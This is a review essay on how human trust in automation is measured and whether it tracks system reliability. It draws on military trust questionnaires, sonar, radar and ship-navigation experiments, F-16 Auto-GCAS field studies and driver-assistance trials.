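*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, a review from the Army's aeromedical laboratory, offers military researchers some guidance on choosing a measure. Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) searched ten years of literature for questionnaires, behavioural measures and physiological measures. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated whether each measure would suit operational flying. The reviewers recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 with caution and rejected 6.

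In their later study of aviators, Ranes and colleagues report that the laboratory's review rated behavioural measures highest: compliance, delegation (handing a task to the automation), intervention, reliance and response time. The two best questionnaires were Jian and colleagues' scale and a six-item questionnaire on the general tendency to trust automation. Some physiological measures also seemed suitable, but Ranes and colleagues left them out of their analysis because all of them reflected physical arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

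Pilots can judge well whether a measure would interfere with a flight, but their approval does not show that it measures trust. Razin and Feigh rate the validity of Jian and colleagues' scale as limited, while the aeromedical review recommends it. The aviator study used only recommended measures, yet the ratings did not match the aviators' use of the system. Either at least one kind of measure was a poor guide to trust in that task, or trust had little influence on what the aviators did. The review calls for research on how well the measures perform in operation, so its recommendations are best treated as a list of candidates.

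### Trust scores in defence acquisition and testing

Defence organisations want trust measures despite these problems. Carnegie Mellon University acknowledged in a 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The Pentagon and the university had set up a centre in 2023 to develop methods, and the Army questionnaire was part of that work.

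An earlier proposal by Anderson and Mun shows how a trust metric can go wrong. They wanted to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems by giving users a score in place of long experience. Hardware, algorithms and communication links would each receive up to 100 points, for a total of 300, like the US Marine Corps fitness test. With equal weights, a drone that scored 100 for hardware, 100 for links and 20 for algorithms would get 220 points, one more than a drone that scored 73 on all three, so an operator who saw only the total would miss the weak algorithms, which they most need to know about.

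The score would also describe the system, so it would measure trustworthiness with the aim of changing trust. Anderson and Mun planned to test whether it affected people's intention to use a system, but treated the effect of an inaccurate score as outside their scope. The main danger is that a convincing but wrong score could create overtrust before anyone had used the system. Anderson and Mun (2021) republished the proposal under the same title, still with the 2019 schedule and without results.

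The Department of Defense's current test rules, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), are more promising. They require operational testers to evaluate "confidence between the user and the DoD system", how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside its normal limits, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Confidence has the same criterion problem as trust, but testers can check the other two against what happens in the test. For example, a tester can feed a false position into a navigation display and record whether the pilot notices and how long it takes. This shows whether the pilot can catch the failure rather than how much the pilot trusts the system, and catching the failure may matter more for safety.

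The manual also provides for testing after model updates and when performance drifts. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) similarly argue in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* that testing should be a process rather than a single event, and that it should begin early in a system's life.

A high trust score is a bad goal for a programme. Razin and Alexander point out that the US defence department's responsible-AI strategy makes trust its desired end state, and that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust. A contractor whose payment depended on the average score could raise it with easy demonstrations, reassuring training or a more attractive display, without correcting any errors. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that a system can gain trust by appearing transparent, whether or not it is. They also report that the crews in the Patriot incidents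 had time to question the system's identification but had been trained to trust it.

A better target is how well operators tell correct outputs from wrong ones in tests that include realistic failures. Raising operators' trust in every output would not improve this. A contractor could still choose failures that are easy to spot, so independent testers should select the failures.

A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, argues that trust should be defined by the operator who must decide in the moment whether to rely on a new tool or go back to a laminated checklist, rather than by policy memos and test reports. Operators know things that a test report can leave out, such as whether a tool is too slow or overheats in the field. But a pilot who has used a tool 500 times usually cannot tell whether it fails once in 1,000 uses or once in 10,000, so operators have to rely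 on other people's tests to learn about rare failures.

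## Controlled experiments on whether trust follows reliability

An experimenter can set a landing aid's true failure rate, which a pilot can rarely learn from experience. The experimenter scripts which outputs will be wrong, so a difference in trust between two versions of the aid should come from their errors. Such experiments can test whether trust moves in the right direction and by the right amount when reliability changes, and whether operators adjust their trust in the function that changed.

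### Mines in sonar images

Knocton and colleagues varied the type of error while keeping the number of errors the same. All 70 participants used the simulated mine detector at its two settings, one of which gave twice as many false alarms as the other. Before each block of images, one group learned which setting was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect, while the other learned nothing about the settings. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire after each block.

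Doubling the false alarms had no significant effect on trust. The researchers expected trust to fall, and they write in their conclusion that it did fall among the uninformed participants, but their analysis found no such effect. Trust may have stayed the same because overall accuracy did. The participants may also not have noticed the extra false alarms, since they got feedback on their answers only during training and a novice can easily mistake a false alarm for a real mine.

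Disclosure did affect trust. Informed participants rated the aid about half a standard deviation higher than uninformed ones (partial eta squared = .06, meaning disclosure accounted for about 6% of the variation). The p-value was .04, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

Higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated, and the disclosure gives some reason to doubt that it was here. According to the published script, the researchers told participants to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of the trials. Those were the rates for images without a mine, and the rates across all images were 12% and 6%. Anyone who took the script literally would therefore have expected twice as many false alarms as the aid gave. The informed participants still trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did, perhaps because they appreciated the warning or blamed the aid less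 for errors they had been told to expect.

The benefit of disclosure is clearer in participants' behavior. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more alerts, even though half of the images in both blocks contained a mine. Informed participants were almost equally willing at both settings, so disclosure seems to have stopped people from copying the aid's bias. Neither disclosure nor the aid itself made participants significantly better at telling mines from other objects. They were right on 81% and 82% of images with the aid, and on 84% in a later block without it.

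Researchers at Dalhousie University, where Knocton and colleagues had recruited their participants, later ran a similar comparison with 50 psychology students. This time each student had two advisers, a detector and a "co-commander" in the next room, and the advice from both was scripted. The detector was wrong on about 31% of the images, and its errors were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly misses for the other. The students rated their trust before the task and after each of three blocks.

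Trust in the detector fell over time in both groups, but the type of error explained only about 1% of the variation in trust, which was not significant. With about 25 people in each group, the researchers could reliably have detected only a large difference. Trust in the co-commander was higher among students whose detector mostly missed mines, but this result only just reached significance (p = .049) and needs repeating. These students also became more confident in themselves, while the others did not. A student who finds a mine the detector missed may credit human skill instead of lowering their opinion of the detector.

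Both experiments differ greatly from a real search. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes operators who quite often inspect entire sonar datasets without finding a threat. In such searches, doubling the false-alarm rate would roughly double the number of false marks an analyst has to check, and trust would probably change.

### Radar images and combat identification

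Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested twelve professional analysts from the Israeli Air Force in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*. The analysts searched images from synthetic aperture radar, an airborne radar that produces sharp pictures quite unlike photographs. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them military targets. A simulated aid drew red rectangles around some of the objects, and 80%, 50% or 33% of its marks were right. The researchers always told the analysts which rate applied. The analysts also searched mirror images of the same scenes without the aid, so each row of the table compares performance on equally difficult images.

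| Aid's marks that were right | Targets found alone | Targets found with aid | Non-targets marked alone | Non-targets marked with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the best aid, the analysts marked more objects of both kinds. With the worst, they marked fewer of both. They had become more or less willing to call something a target, and Setter and colleagues found no significant change in their ability to tell targets from other objects. (This is hard to check, because the signs in the published column of sensitivity differences contradict the labels of the columns next to it.)

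The shift was in a sensible direction, but its size is hard to judge. With the 33% aid, the analysts missed more targets than they did alone. That could still be reasonable if more than a third of all the objects were targets, because a marked object would then be less likely than average to be a target, but the researchers do not report that share. They also did not ask the analysts to rate their trust, so the experiment shows that dependence followed a disclosed error rate, but not whether trust did.

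Disclosure matters in combat identification because soldiers have to judge what it means when an aid gets no reply. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, in 2009 work cited by Knocton and colleagues, studied an aid in which a device on a soldier's rifle signals the person in its sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but silence could come from an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. How far a soldier should treat silence as a sign of an enemy depends on how often it comes from one. In their simulation, people who knew this figure adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than people who had to work it out.

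Both groups of researchers measured dependence by response bias, the general readiness to say "target". This measure can't show whether people felt differently about the aid.

### Changes in overall accuracy

A more direct test is to vary the reliability of the whole aid. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 208 and 163 people. Participants used a simulated forecast to decide whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least six inches of snow fell. The task was neither sensing nor navigation, but a forecast, like a position estimate, gives a number that is always slightly wrong. The forecast led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Its errors came from the unpredictability of the weather in the first experiment and from faulty calculations in the second.

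Trust, dependence and accuracy were all higher with the better forecast. But people reported high trust in both forecasts, so their ratings of the two did not differ very sharply. They also tended to depend on the very reliable forecast less than they should have.

Short also describes four earlier experiments that compared an aid of 65% to 70% reliability with one of 90% to 100%. Three, which involved uncrewed vehicles or a team of soldiers, found higher trust in the more reliable aid. The fourth, which used a simulated coffee factory, did not. Trust ratings from the Army's drone operators also hardly differed between a 70% and a 90% accurate aid.

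The snowfall task also shows why an error rate should be defined to suit the decision. A forecast of three inches when five fall and a forecast of four inches when six fall are both wrong by two inches, but only the second leads to the wrong decision about whether to close the school. An operator who judged forecasts by the decisions they led to would count only the second error, while one who compared the numbers would count both. Alert limits address the same problem in navigation.

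Some experiments have tested advice with no reliability at all. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two in which people identified possible threats in a simulated military task, then heard from a robot that agreed or disagreed with them at random. They should have ignored the robot, but listening to it reduced their accuracy by about 20%. They were more likely to change their answer if it had been wrong, which limited the harm somewhat, and less likely to change it after identifying someone as a civilian ally than as an enemy. The paper calls this overtrust, although reversed decisions measure dependence rather than trust.

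Timing errors also affect trust. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 36 people drive through a roundabout in a simulator with a collision warning that sometimes came too early or too late. They randomly assigned drivers to a group with mostly small timing errors or a group with larger ones. The small-error group trusted the warning more, and its trust rose over time while the other group's fell. Within the high-error group, larger errors also reduced trust and made driving less safe.

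The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because the groups differed only by chance and in the warning they received. Drivers also probably noticed the errors easily, since they could see the other cars. But the experiment can't show that trust changed by the right amount, because no particular trust rating corresponds to a warning that is one second late.

### Watching an autonomous ship

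In all of these experiments, the aid made errors. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether trust also changes when the system succeeds every time. The 26 participants, all seafarers and including captains, mates and pilots, watched a simulated bulk carrier meet a container ship approaching from the carrier's right. The researchers had told them that the carrier was autonomous, but an experienced ship operator was secretly steering it according to a plan. The participants could not intervene, and the ships never collided.

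The international collision regulations require a ship in the carrier's position to give way, normally by turning right and passing behind the other vessel. In different runs, participants saw the carrier turn right early, at the usual time, or at the last moment, or turn left at the usual time, against the rules. After each run they rated their trust on a seven-point scale for five stages: at the start, during routine sailing, while the ship chose its manoeuvre, while it carried out the manoeuvre, and at the end.

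Trust was lower when the carrier turned left than when it turned right at the same time (p < .001). Both turns avoided the collision, so counting only collisions would have made them look equally reliable. The seafarers evidently also considered whether the ship followed the rules. This makes sense because other crews expect a ship to follow them, and a left turn that worked once may cause an accident if the other ship also turns. In Baldvinsson's simulator study, *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, seven experienced navigators likewise had little trust in another vessel they believed was breaking the rules.

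The effect of timing is less certain. Song and colleagues conclude that early and last-minute turns reduce trust, and the averages are consistent with this, but the only significant difference they report between manoeuvres is between right and left.

Trust also fell when the ship began to choose its manoeuvre, stayed low during the turn and partly recovered by the end. Average ratings at the five stages ranged only from 3.62 to 3.94, a difference of about a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation, although the researchers call the fall sharp. The pattern did not differ significantly between the four manoeuvres, so trust seems to have dipped even when the ship turned the right way at the right time. The seafarers were probably reacting to the danger of the encounter rather than to anything the ship did wrong, so it would be a mistake for a monitoring system to treat such a dip as a sign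 of lost confidence.

Another weakness is that the seafarers gave all five ratings after the run, when they already knew what the ship had done. If they had just watched it make an illegal left turn, their rating of "initial trust" may partly reflect annoyance at the turn.

### The Bayesian network

Song and colleagues also used the ratings to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a table of probabilities that depends on the quantities with arrows leading to it. The network includes the seafarer's trust at each of the five stages, classed as low (ratings of 1 or 2), medium (3 to 5) or high (6 or 7). Trust at each stage after the first depends on trust at the stage before. Initial trust depends on the seafarer's age, experience and type of ship. The direction and timing of the turn affect trust at the stage where the ship chooses its manoeuvre. Final trust also depends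 on how competent and safe the seafarer found the ship.

An invented example shows how the network passes probabilities along. Suppose the probability of high trust is 30% when the ship chooses its manoeuvre. If high trust has an 80% chance of staying high during the turn, and lower trust has a 5% chance of becoming high, the probability of high trust during the turn is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275.

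With the probabilities from the experiment, the network gives a 28% chance of high trust during a right turn at the usual time, the highest for any manoeuvre. Low trust is most likely during a left turn, at 33%.

The network is a useful summary of the ratings, but there were too few seafarers to fill in its tables reliably. Three age groups, three levels of experience and three types of ship make 27 combinations, and there were only 26 participants. The table for the choice of manoeuvre includes early and last-minute left turns, which nobody saw. The researchers estimated some other inputs, such as how often ships turn left, from expert judgement. They then examined how the network's output changed with its inputs, which doesn't show how well it predicts the trust of new seafarers.

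Perceived competence had the strongest influence on high final trust. This is not very surprising, since participants rated both after watching the same run, and someone who thinks a ship handled an encounter well will usually say they trust it.

The network's main limitation for testing whether trust follows reliability is that it has no measure of the ship's performance. Song and colleagues left performance out because it hardly varied in the experiment. The network can therefore describe how trust passes from one stage to the next, but not how a near miss would affect it.

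### Navigators who could act

In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) put 24 professional navigators in bridge simulators in Sweden and the UK. In half of the runs, the electronic chart showed the next seven waypoints of other ships' planned routes and could predict where the ships would meet. The display used a simple calculation on the routes other ships had broadcast, with no machine learning, and it was right only as long as those ships kept to their plans.

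Seventeen of the 24 participants considered the route information trustworthy most of the time or always. When it was displayed, participants acted earlier, at an average distance of 4.1 nautical miles instead of 3.6, and passed other ships at 1.1 miles instead of 0.9. But they broke the collision regulations 11 times with the display and twice without it. The researchers counted strictly, including manoeuvres that the two ships had agreed by radio, and they warn that they had too little data to draw statistical conclusions.

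Whether these navigators trusted the display too much depends on what they trusted it for. Its designers meant it for long-range planning, where a ship's intended route is useful to know. At close range, the regulations require officers to judge the risk from how the other ship is moving, and the intended route may be out of date. Navigators' answers to a single question about whether the information is trustworthy cannot show which use they have in mind. Fourteen of the navigators rated the risk of overreliance as high or extremely high.

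A later experiment by the same group tested an aid that suggests manoeuvres. For *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) recruited 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students. The aid, made by Wärtsilä, calculates changes of course or speed, assuming that all other ships will hold theirs. The researchers interviewed the navigators after three traffic situations. They did not insert errors or ask for trust ratings.

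The navigators judged the aid mainly by whether it agreed with their own plan. If an early suggestion differed from that plan, they quickly dismissed the aid, and some called it potentially dangerous. They seemed more tolerant of a later mismatch if the early suggestions had matched. The first few recommendations similarly influenced trust ratings in the F-16 simulator.

Agreement with the navigator's own plan is a reasonable test of an aid when the navigator is an expert, whose plan is usually good. But the test misses errors that the navigator and the aid share, and it counts against the aid when the aid's plan is better. It also makes trust depend on the order of the suggestions. Two officers could see the same ten suggestions, eight of which match their plans, and form different opinions of the aid because one saw the two mismatches first.

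### Direction, amount and function

The table compares the experiments that changed a system's behaviour in a controlled way.

| Task | Participants | What differed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, one adviser | 70 novices | Twice the false alarms, same accuracy | No significant change in trust |
| Sonar, one adviser | The same 70 | Settings disclosed or not | Trust higher by half a standard deviation when disclosed |
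| Sonar, two advisers | 50 students | Mostly false alarms or mostly misses, same accuracy | No significant difference in trust in the detector |
| Radar images | 12 experts | 80%, 50% or 33% of marks right, always disclosed | More willing to mark targets with a better aid; trust not rated |
| Snowfall forecasts | 208 and 163 people | Right 70% or 90% of the time | Trust higher at 90%, but high at both |
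| Roundabout warnings | 36 drivers | Small or large timing errors | Trust higher and rising with small errors, falling with large ones |
| Autonomous ship | 26 seafarers | Direction and timing of a successful turn | Trust lower when the ship turned against the rules |

Trust usually rises when an aid becomes more accurate overall and falls when it makes errors that people can see. The exceptions, such as the Army experiment, tend to involve small samples or errors that have little consequence for the operator.

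There is much less evidence that trust moves by the right amount. None of these experiments put trust and reliability on a common scale. The limited evidence suggests that people often react too weakly to reliability. Short's participants trusted a forecast that was wrong three times in ten, and people followed a robot whose advice was worthless. Weak reactions in behaviour may occur partly because trust ratings generally respond more strongly to reliability than dependence does.

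The least tested of the three questions is whether trust follows the reliability of the right function. The sonar experiments used a single trust score, which can hide the answer. At the higher false-alarm setting, a perfectly calibrated analyst would trust the aid's alerts less and its silences more, but might still give the same overall rating as an analyst who had not noticed the difference.

Which figure researchers disclose also matters. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing the effect of telling operators how often alerts are right, which may guide them better than error rates do. That figure would have to be measured in a realistic search area, where mines are rare.

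Operators also learn different things from seeing errors and from being told how often they occur. Drivers who saw a warning come late could learn when it tended to fail, whereas someone told that an aid is 80% reliable learns how often to expect an error but not where. Disclosure is most useful where operators cannot see the errors themselves, as in mine hunting, and it works from the first image. The radar analysts adjusted to three error rates within blocks of 12 images, which would hardly have been enough to work out the rates without being told.

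### Experts and scripted errors

None of these experiments compared how novices' and experts' trust in the same aid changed. Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to recognise the aid's errors more quickly than their participants did. If so, false alarms might reduce experts' trust even though they did not affect novices'. Song and colleagues' experiment provides slight evidence that experience matters. Seafarers with less than five years at sea reported steadily high trust, while the trust of those with more than eight years started lower and gradually declined. But the less experienced group had only five people, and experience had no significant effect on trust overall.

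The bigger limitation is that no system in the table used machine learning. The sonar and radar aids were simulated, and a person played the part of the autonomous ship. Scripting allows a fair comparison, but scripted errors may not resemble a neural network's. A network trained on sonar images is likely to give false alarms on rocks that look like mines, and these will often fool the analyst too. An analyst who agrees with a false alarm and never learns it was wrong has no reason to trust the network less. If a script places false alarms on ordinary patches of seabed, people will catch more of them, and their trust will appear to follow reliability better than it would in service.

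*AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) tested a real neural network with operators, who classified high-resolution sonar images with several levels of help, from none to network answers accompanied by a heat map of the pixels that had influenced them most. The heat maps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications, although half of the operators saw some use in them. The experiment varied the form of the help but not its reliability, so it does not show whether trust would have changed with the network's error rate.

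Researchers could vary reliability without scripting the errors by training two versions of a mine-detection network on different amounts of data, or by using one network on both sand, where it works well, and rock, where it does not. They would lose exact control over each error, but could still count the errors afterwards using images in which the position of every mine is known.

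## What field studies show

Outside the laboratory, systems make unscripted errors that operators have good reason to care about, but researchers have to find out for themselves when the system was wrong. How much a field study can reveal about whether trust follows reliability depends on whether the researchers measured trust, whether anyone logged the system's errors, and whether the researchers linked the two for the same operator over the same period. Without that link, a squadron's average trust might rise in a year when false warnings fell, even though the pilots who gained trust were not the ones who saw fewer false warnings.

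### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Some of the most detailed field research concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted in a tight turn. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system is rule-based. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can override it or switch it off.

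Collision avoidance systems before Auto-GCAS only gave warnings, which were often false and could not help an unconscious pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the developers of Auto-GCAS tried to avoid nuisance activations, in which the system takes control before the pilot thinks it necessary. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

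The resulting limit was 1.5 seconds, measured back from the last moment when a maximum-performance pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier developers had used height above the ground instead. An aircraft descending at 50 metres per second loses 75 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres, so no single height would suit both.

After an online survey, Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots for 20 minutes to an hour and looked for recurring themes. The main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, a manoeuvre that matched their training, and two arrows on the head-up display that move together as an activation approaches.

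Interviews like these are good evidence of what pilots consider important. They don't show how much trust would fall if nuisance activations became more common, because the researchers had no series of trust scores to compare with a count of activations. The reliability figure they cite is the share of past crashes of this kind that engineers designed the system to prevent, which is up to 98%. This figure is comparable to a mine detector's hit rate and doesn't measure the share of activations that are unnecessary, which is what the pilots cared about most.

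Some of the pilots' trust was unrelated to the system's errors. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report that most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and that this raised their trust in the system before they had flown with it. The pilots also thought that younger colleagues accepted automation more readily, and a few expected pilots from some other countries to comply with it more. Both views were opinions about other people, and all 15 participants were born in the US.

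Lyons and colleagues also worried about overtrust. A pilot who believed the system would always prevent a crash might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrows could encourage this, because they help a pilot judge how close to the ground the aircraft can go before the system takes over.

### Operational F-16 pilots

Test pilots had helped set the nuisance limit, so pilots in ordinary squadrons might well have trusted the system less. In a later online survey, 142 operational fighter pilots answered questions about Auto-GCAS and themselves. Their trust was related to their personal characteristics, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation. These factors correspond roughly to the three layers of trust Hoff and Bashir proposed.

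Only 17 of the 142 pilots (about 12%) had experienced an activation. The other 125 must have based their trust on training, other people's accounts and flights on which the system had done nothing. Those flights gave them little evidence of how it would behave in an emergency, since individual operators learn very little from events this rare.

Lachance (2015) reports in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that researchers sent out a large survey in April 2015, two months after the Air Force credited the system with its first save, over Syria. If this was the survey the 142 pilots answered, most of the activations they reported were probably not credited saves. They may have been nuisance activations, deliberate demonstrations or unrecorded saves. These would affect trust in different ways, so a survey that asks only whether a pilot has had an activation cannot show whether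 trust followed performance.

Lachance also describes the plan for a four-year field study at bases in the US, Italy and South Korea. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, report results from the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. They conclude that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately. Pilots had a healthy scepticism towards it, and their trust drew on its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved. Pilots also said that activations had not damaged its reputation, which surprised the researchers.

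The conclusion that trust was appropriate is plausible, but it is based on interviews, not a comparison with an error record. That record matters because pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware problems, which protected their trust in the system as a whole. Maintenance records could show whether they were right. Even if they were, a pilot whose aircraft has a faulty sensor should trust the system less until the sensor is repaired, because a crash is no less likely when hardware is to blame.

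Ho and colleagues also found that the arrows could change how pilots fly in operations, which partly supports the earlier concern about overtrust. To test that concern properly, researchers would need to compare flight data, such as how close to the ground pilots flew in training, for the same pilots before and after they received the system.

### What credited saves show

On a page from before June 2019, Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, so neither is an independent source, but some of the saves are hard to dispute. Lockheed Martin describes one in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system pulled the aircraft up as he came round.

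Saves are strong evidence that the system is useful but poor evidence of its error rates, because the number of saves can only rise. To calculate the share of impending crashes that the system prevents, researchers would also have to count the crashes it failed to prevent. To find out how many of its activations were necessary, they would have to count the nuisance activations.

Saves are also rare for any one squadron. More than 600 F-16s had the system at the time, which works out to about one save per 50 aircraft in over four years. Most pilots would have learned of saves from colleagues, the news or a published cockpit video. Such stories give sceptical pilots a good reason to leave the system on, but pilots who hear only about saves will tend to overestimate how well it works.

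### Driver assistance over weeks and months

Cars provide much more data because people use driver assistance almost every day and cameras can record each trip. Most of the research concerns Level 2 systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises and stays ready to take over. These systems generally use learned components to recognise lanes and vehicles and conventional software to control the car.

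Field studies show most clearly that drivers pay less attention as they get used to a system. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

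A second trial compared three groups of drivers, 29 in total, over four weeks. According to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, two groups became less attentive in the second half of the trial, while the third was often distracted from the beginning. The paper suggests that the third group may have lost focus sooner because they drove a lot in conditions where the system works well. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that this group was distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The software differed between groups, but the researchers could not tell whether this had any effect.

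IIHS also followed 14people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that the drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention-related warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly prevented a stronger warning. Over the month, they learned the sequence of warnings and adapted to it.

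The car issues these warnings when it classifies the driver as inattentive, even if Autopilot is steering well. The 3,858 warnings therefore record the drivers' behaviour, not the system's errors. Quick responses show that drivers had learned how to satisfy the attention monitor, but not whether their trust matched how well the car stayed in its lane.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) describes a study in which researchers repeatedly asked drivers about trust. Participants drove Level 2 cars in everyday traffic for several weeks, with experimental sessions before and after. As they gained experience, they became more willing to give up control, more comfortable without close monitoring and more likely to report doing other things while driving. The number of system warnings also rose. Unexpectedly,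 trust did not appear to influence attention or intentions to use the system.

The last result agrees with the weak correlations between trust and dependence in laboratory studies. It also means researchers should not treat a fall in attention as a measure of rising trust. Drivers may look away because they are bored, because nothing has gone wrong or because the attention monitor allows it. In the experimental sessions, workload was higher with the automation than without it, possibly because drivers watched the road more closely. They may have been more careful during a test than on an ordinary trip several weeks later.

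How often people use a system is not a clear sign of how much they trust it. In *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022) recorded new users for one month without driver assistance and two months with it. Tesla drivers used the automation for 63% of their time on highways and BMW drivers for 57%. Use was highest in slow stop-and-go traffic, where manual driving is tedious and a mistake usually does less damage. A driver who spends more time in traffic jams could therefore have a higher usage rate without having more trust in the car.

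Trust seems to rise early and then level off, at least when people meet few problems, as in the cruise-control study that Walker and colleagues describe. Higher trust and less monitoring could be reasonable responses to a good system, but they are more worrying with Level 2 systems because, as IIHS points out, these have trouble with many common road features. To tell whether a particular driver trusts the car too much or monitors it too little, researchers would need to know how often it made mistakes on that driver's roads.

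Interviews in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) help explain how trust forms. Users said they became comfortable through repeated use in different conditions. One said the car swerved out of the way when another vehicle ran a red light, and felt the system had saved them. After such experiences, people often felt comfortable using the system in more situations. Another participant felt nervous when switching back to manual driving.

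The drivers themselves credited the system with these saves, which have the same limitations as the Air Force's. A driver can't know what would have happened without the system, and a system that avoids one collision may still handle roadworks badly. One participant said that the car sometimes slows down for hazards the driver has not yet noticed. The car may have detected a hazard early, but a driver who never sees the hazard can't tell early detection from a false alarm, and will probably assume the car was right if they already trust it.

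*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines takeovers in everyday driving, which are another possible source of data. Takeover logs are useful for finding system errors, but drivers also take over for many reasons when the system is working properly, and they may not intervene when they fail to notice an error. Counting only the errors that led to a takeover would leave out the cases in which overtrust was most dangerous.

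### Ferries and ship bridges

Research on ships goes into more depth about why crews trust a system. *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* presents Aalberg's doctoral research with the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Researchers spent nine days on automated car ferries on three routes and interviewed 31 seafarers (one table in the presentation totals 33). The ferries had an auto-crossing system, which keeps the vessel on a predefined route, and some could also dock automatically. This is conventional automation that cannot warn of a collision or steer around another vessel, so the crew has to keep a full lookout.

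The seafarers trusted these systems highly and sometimes relied on them too much. Their trust had grown gradually as they saw the systems perform adequately. They judged the systems by whether the ferry did what they would have done. F-16 pilots also valued a familiar manoeuvre, and navigators in simulator studies dismissed suggestions that differed from their own plans.

One crew's use of the system in fog shows how misleading a log can be. When an alarm goes off near the dock, the procedures require the navigator to take over. If nobody responds, the ferry makes an emergency stop at a set point and stays there. The crew ignored the alarm so that the ferry would hold its position while they studied their surroundings before docking.

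The crew was paying close attention and had good reason to expect the stop, but in a log they would appear to have failed to respond to an alarm, perhaps through inattention or too much trust in the automatic docking. They were also using an emergency function for a purpose that the procedures did not allow, so their confidence may have gone beyond what anyone had tested. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilful adaptation or a drift towards unsafe practice. Deciding would require data on how often the emergency stop holds the ferry in place in different winds and currents.

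Local customs also make it harder to define an error. Some captains said that insisting on their right of way under the collision regulations could be dangerous, because large cruise ships in those waters expected ferries to wait. In the simulator experiment by Song and colleagues, by contrast, seafarers trusted an autonomous ship less when it made a turn that broke the regulations. Compiling an error log for a ship's navigation aid would therefore require experts who know the area as well as the rules.

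Almost 7,000 people on Norwegian ships answered a survey in 2023. On a five-point scale, 2,016 bridge officers rated their trust in the automation they already had at 4.08. Trust in increased autonomy averaged 2.19 among all the seafarers. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the second group included more than bridge officers and was asked whether autonomous vessels and further automation would make seafaring safer. A captain might trust the present autopilot completely and still expect unmanned ships to cause accidents.

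Professional identity seems to affect attitudes to autonomy. In a survey of seafarers, each additional point of professional commitment was associated with 21% lower trust in autonomy. Average commitment was 4.67 out of 5, so a one-point difference is the gap between a typical seafarer and an unusually uncommitted one. Because the survey measured commitment and trust at the same time, it cannot establish that commitment caused the lower trust.

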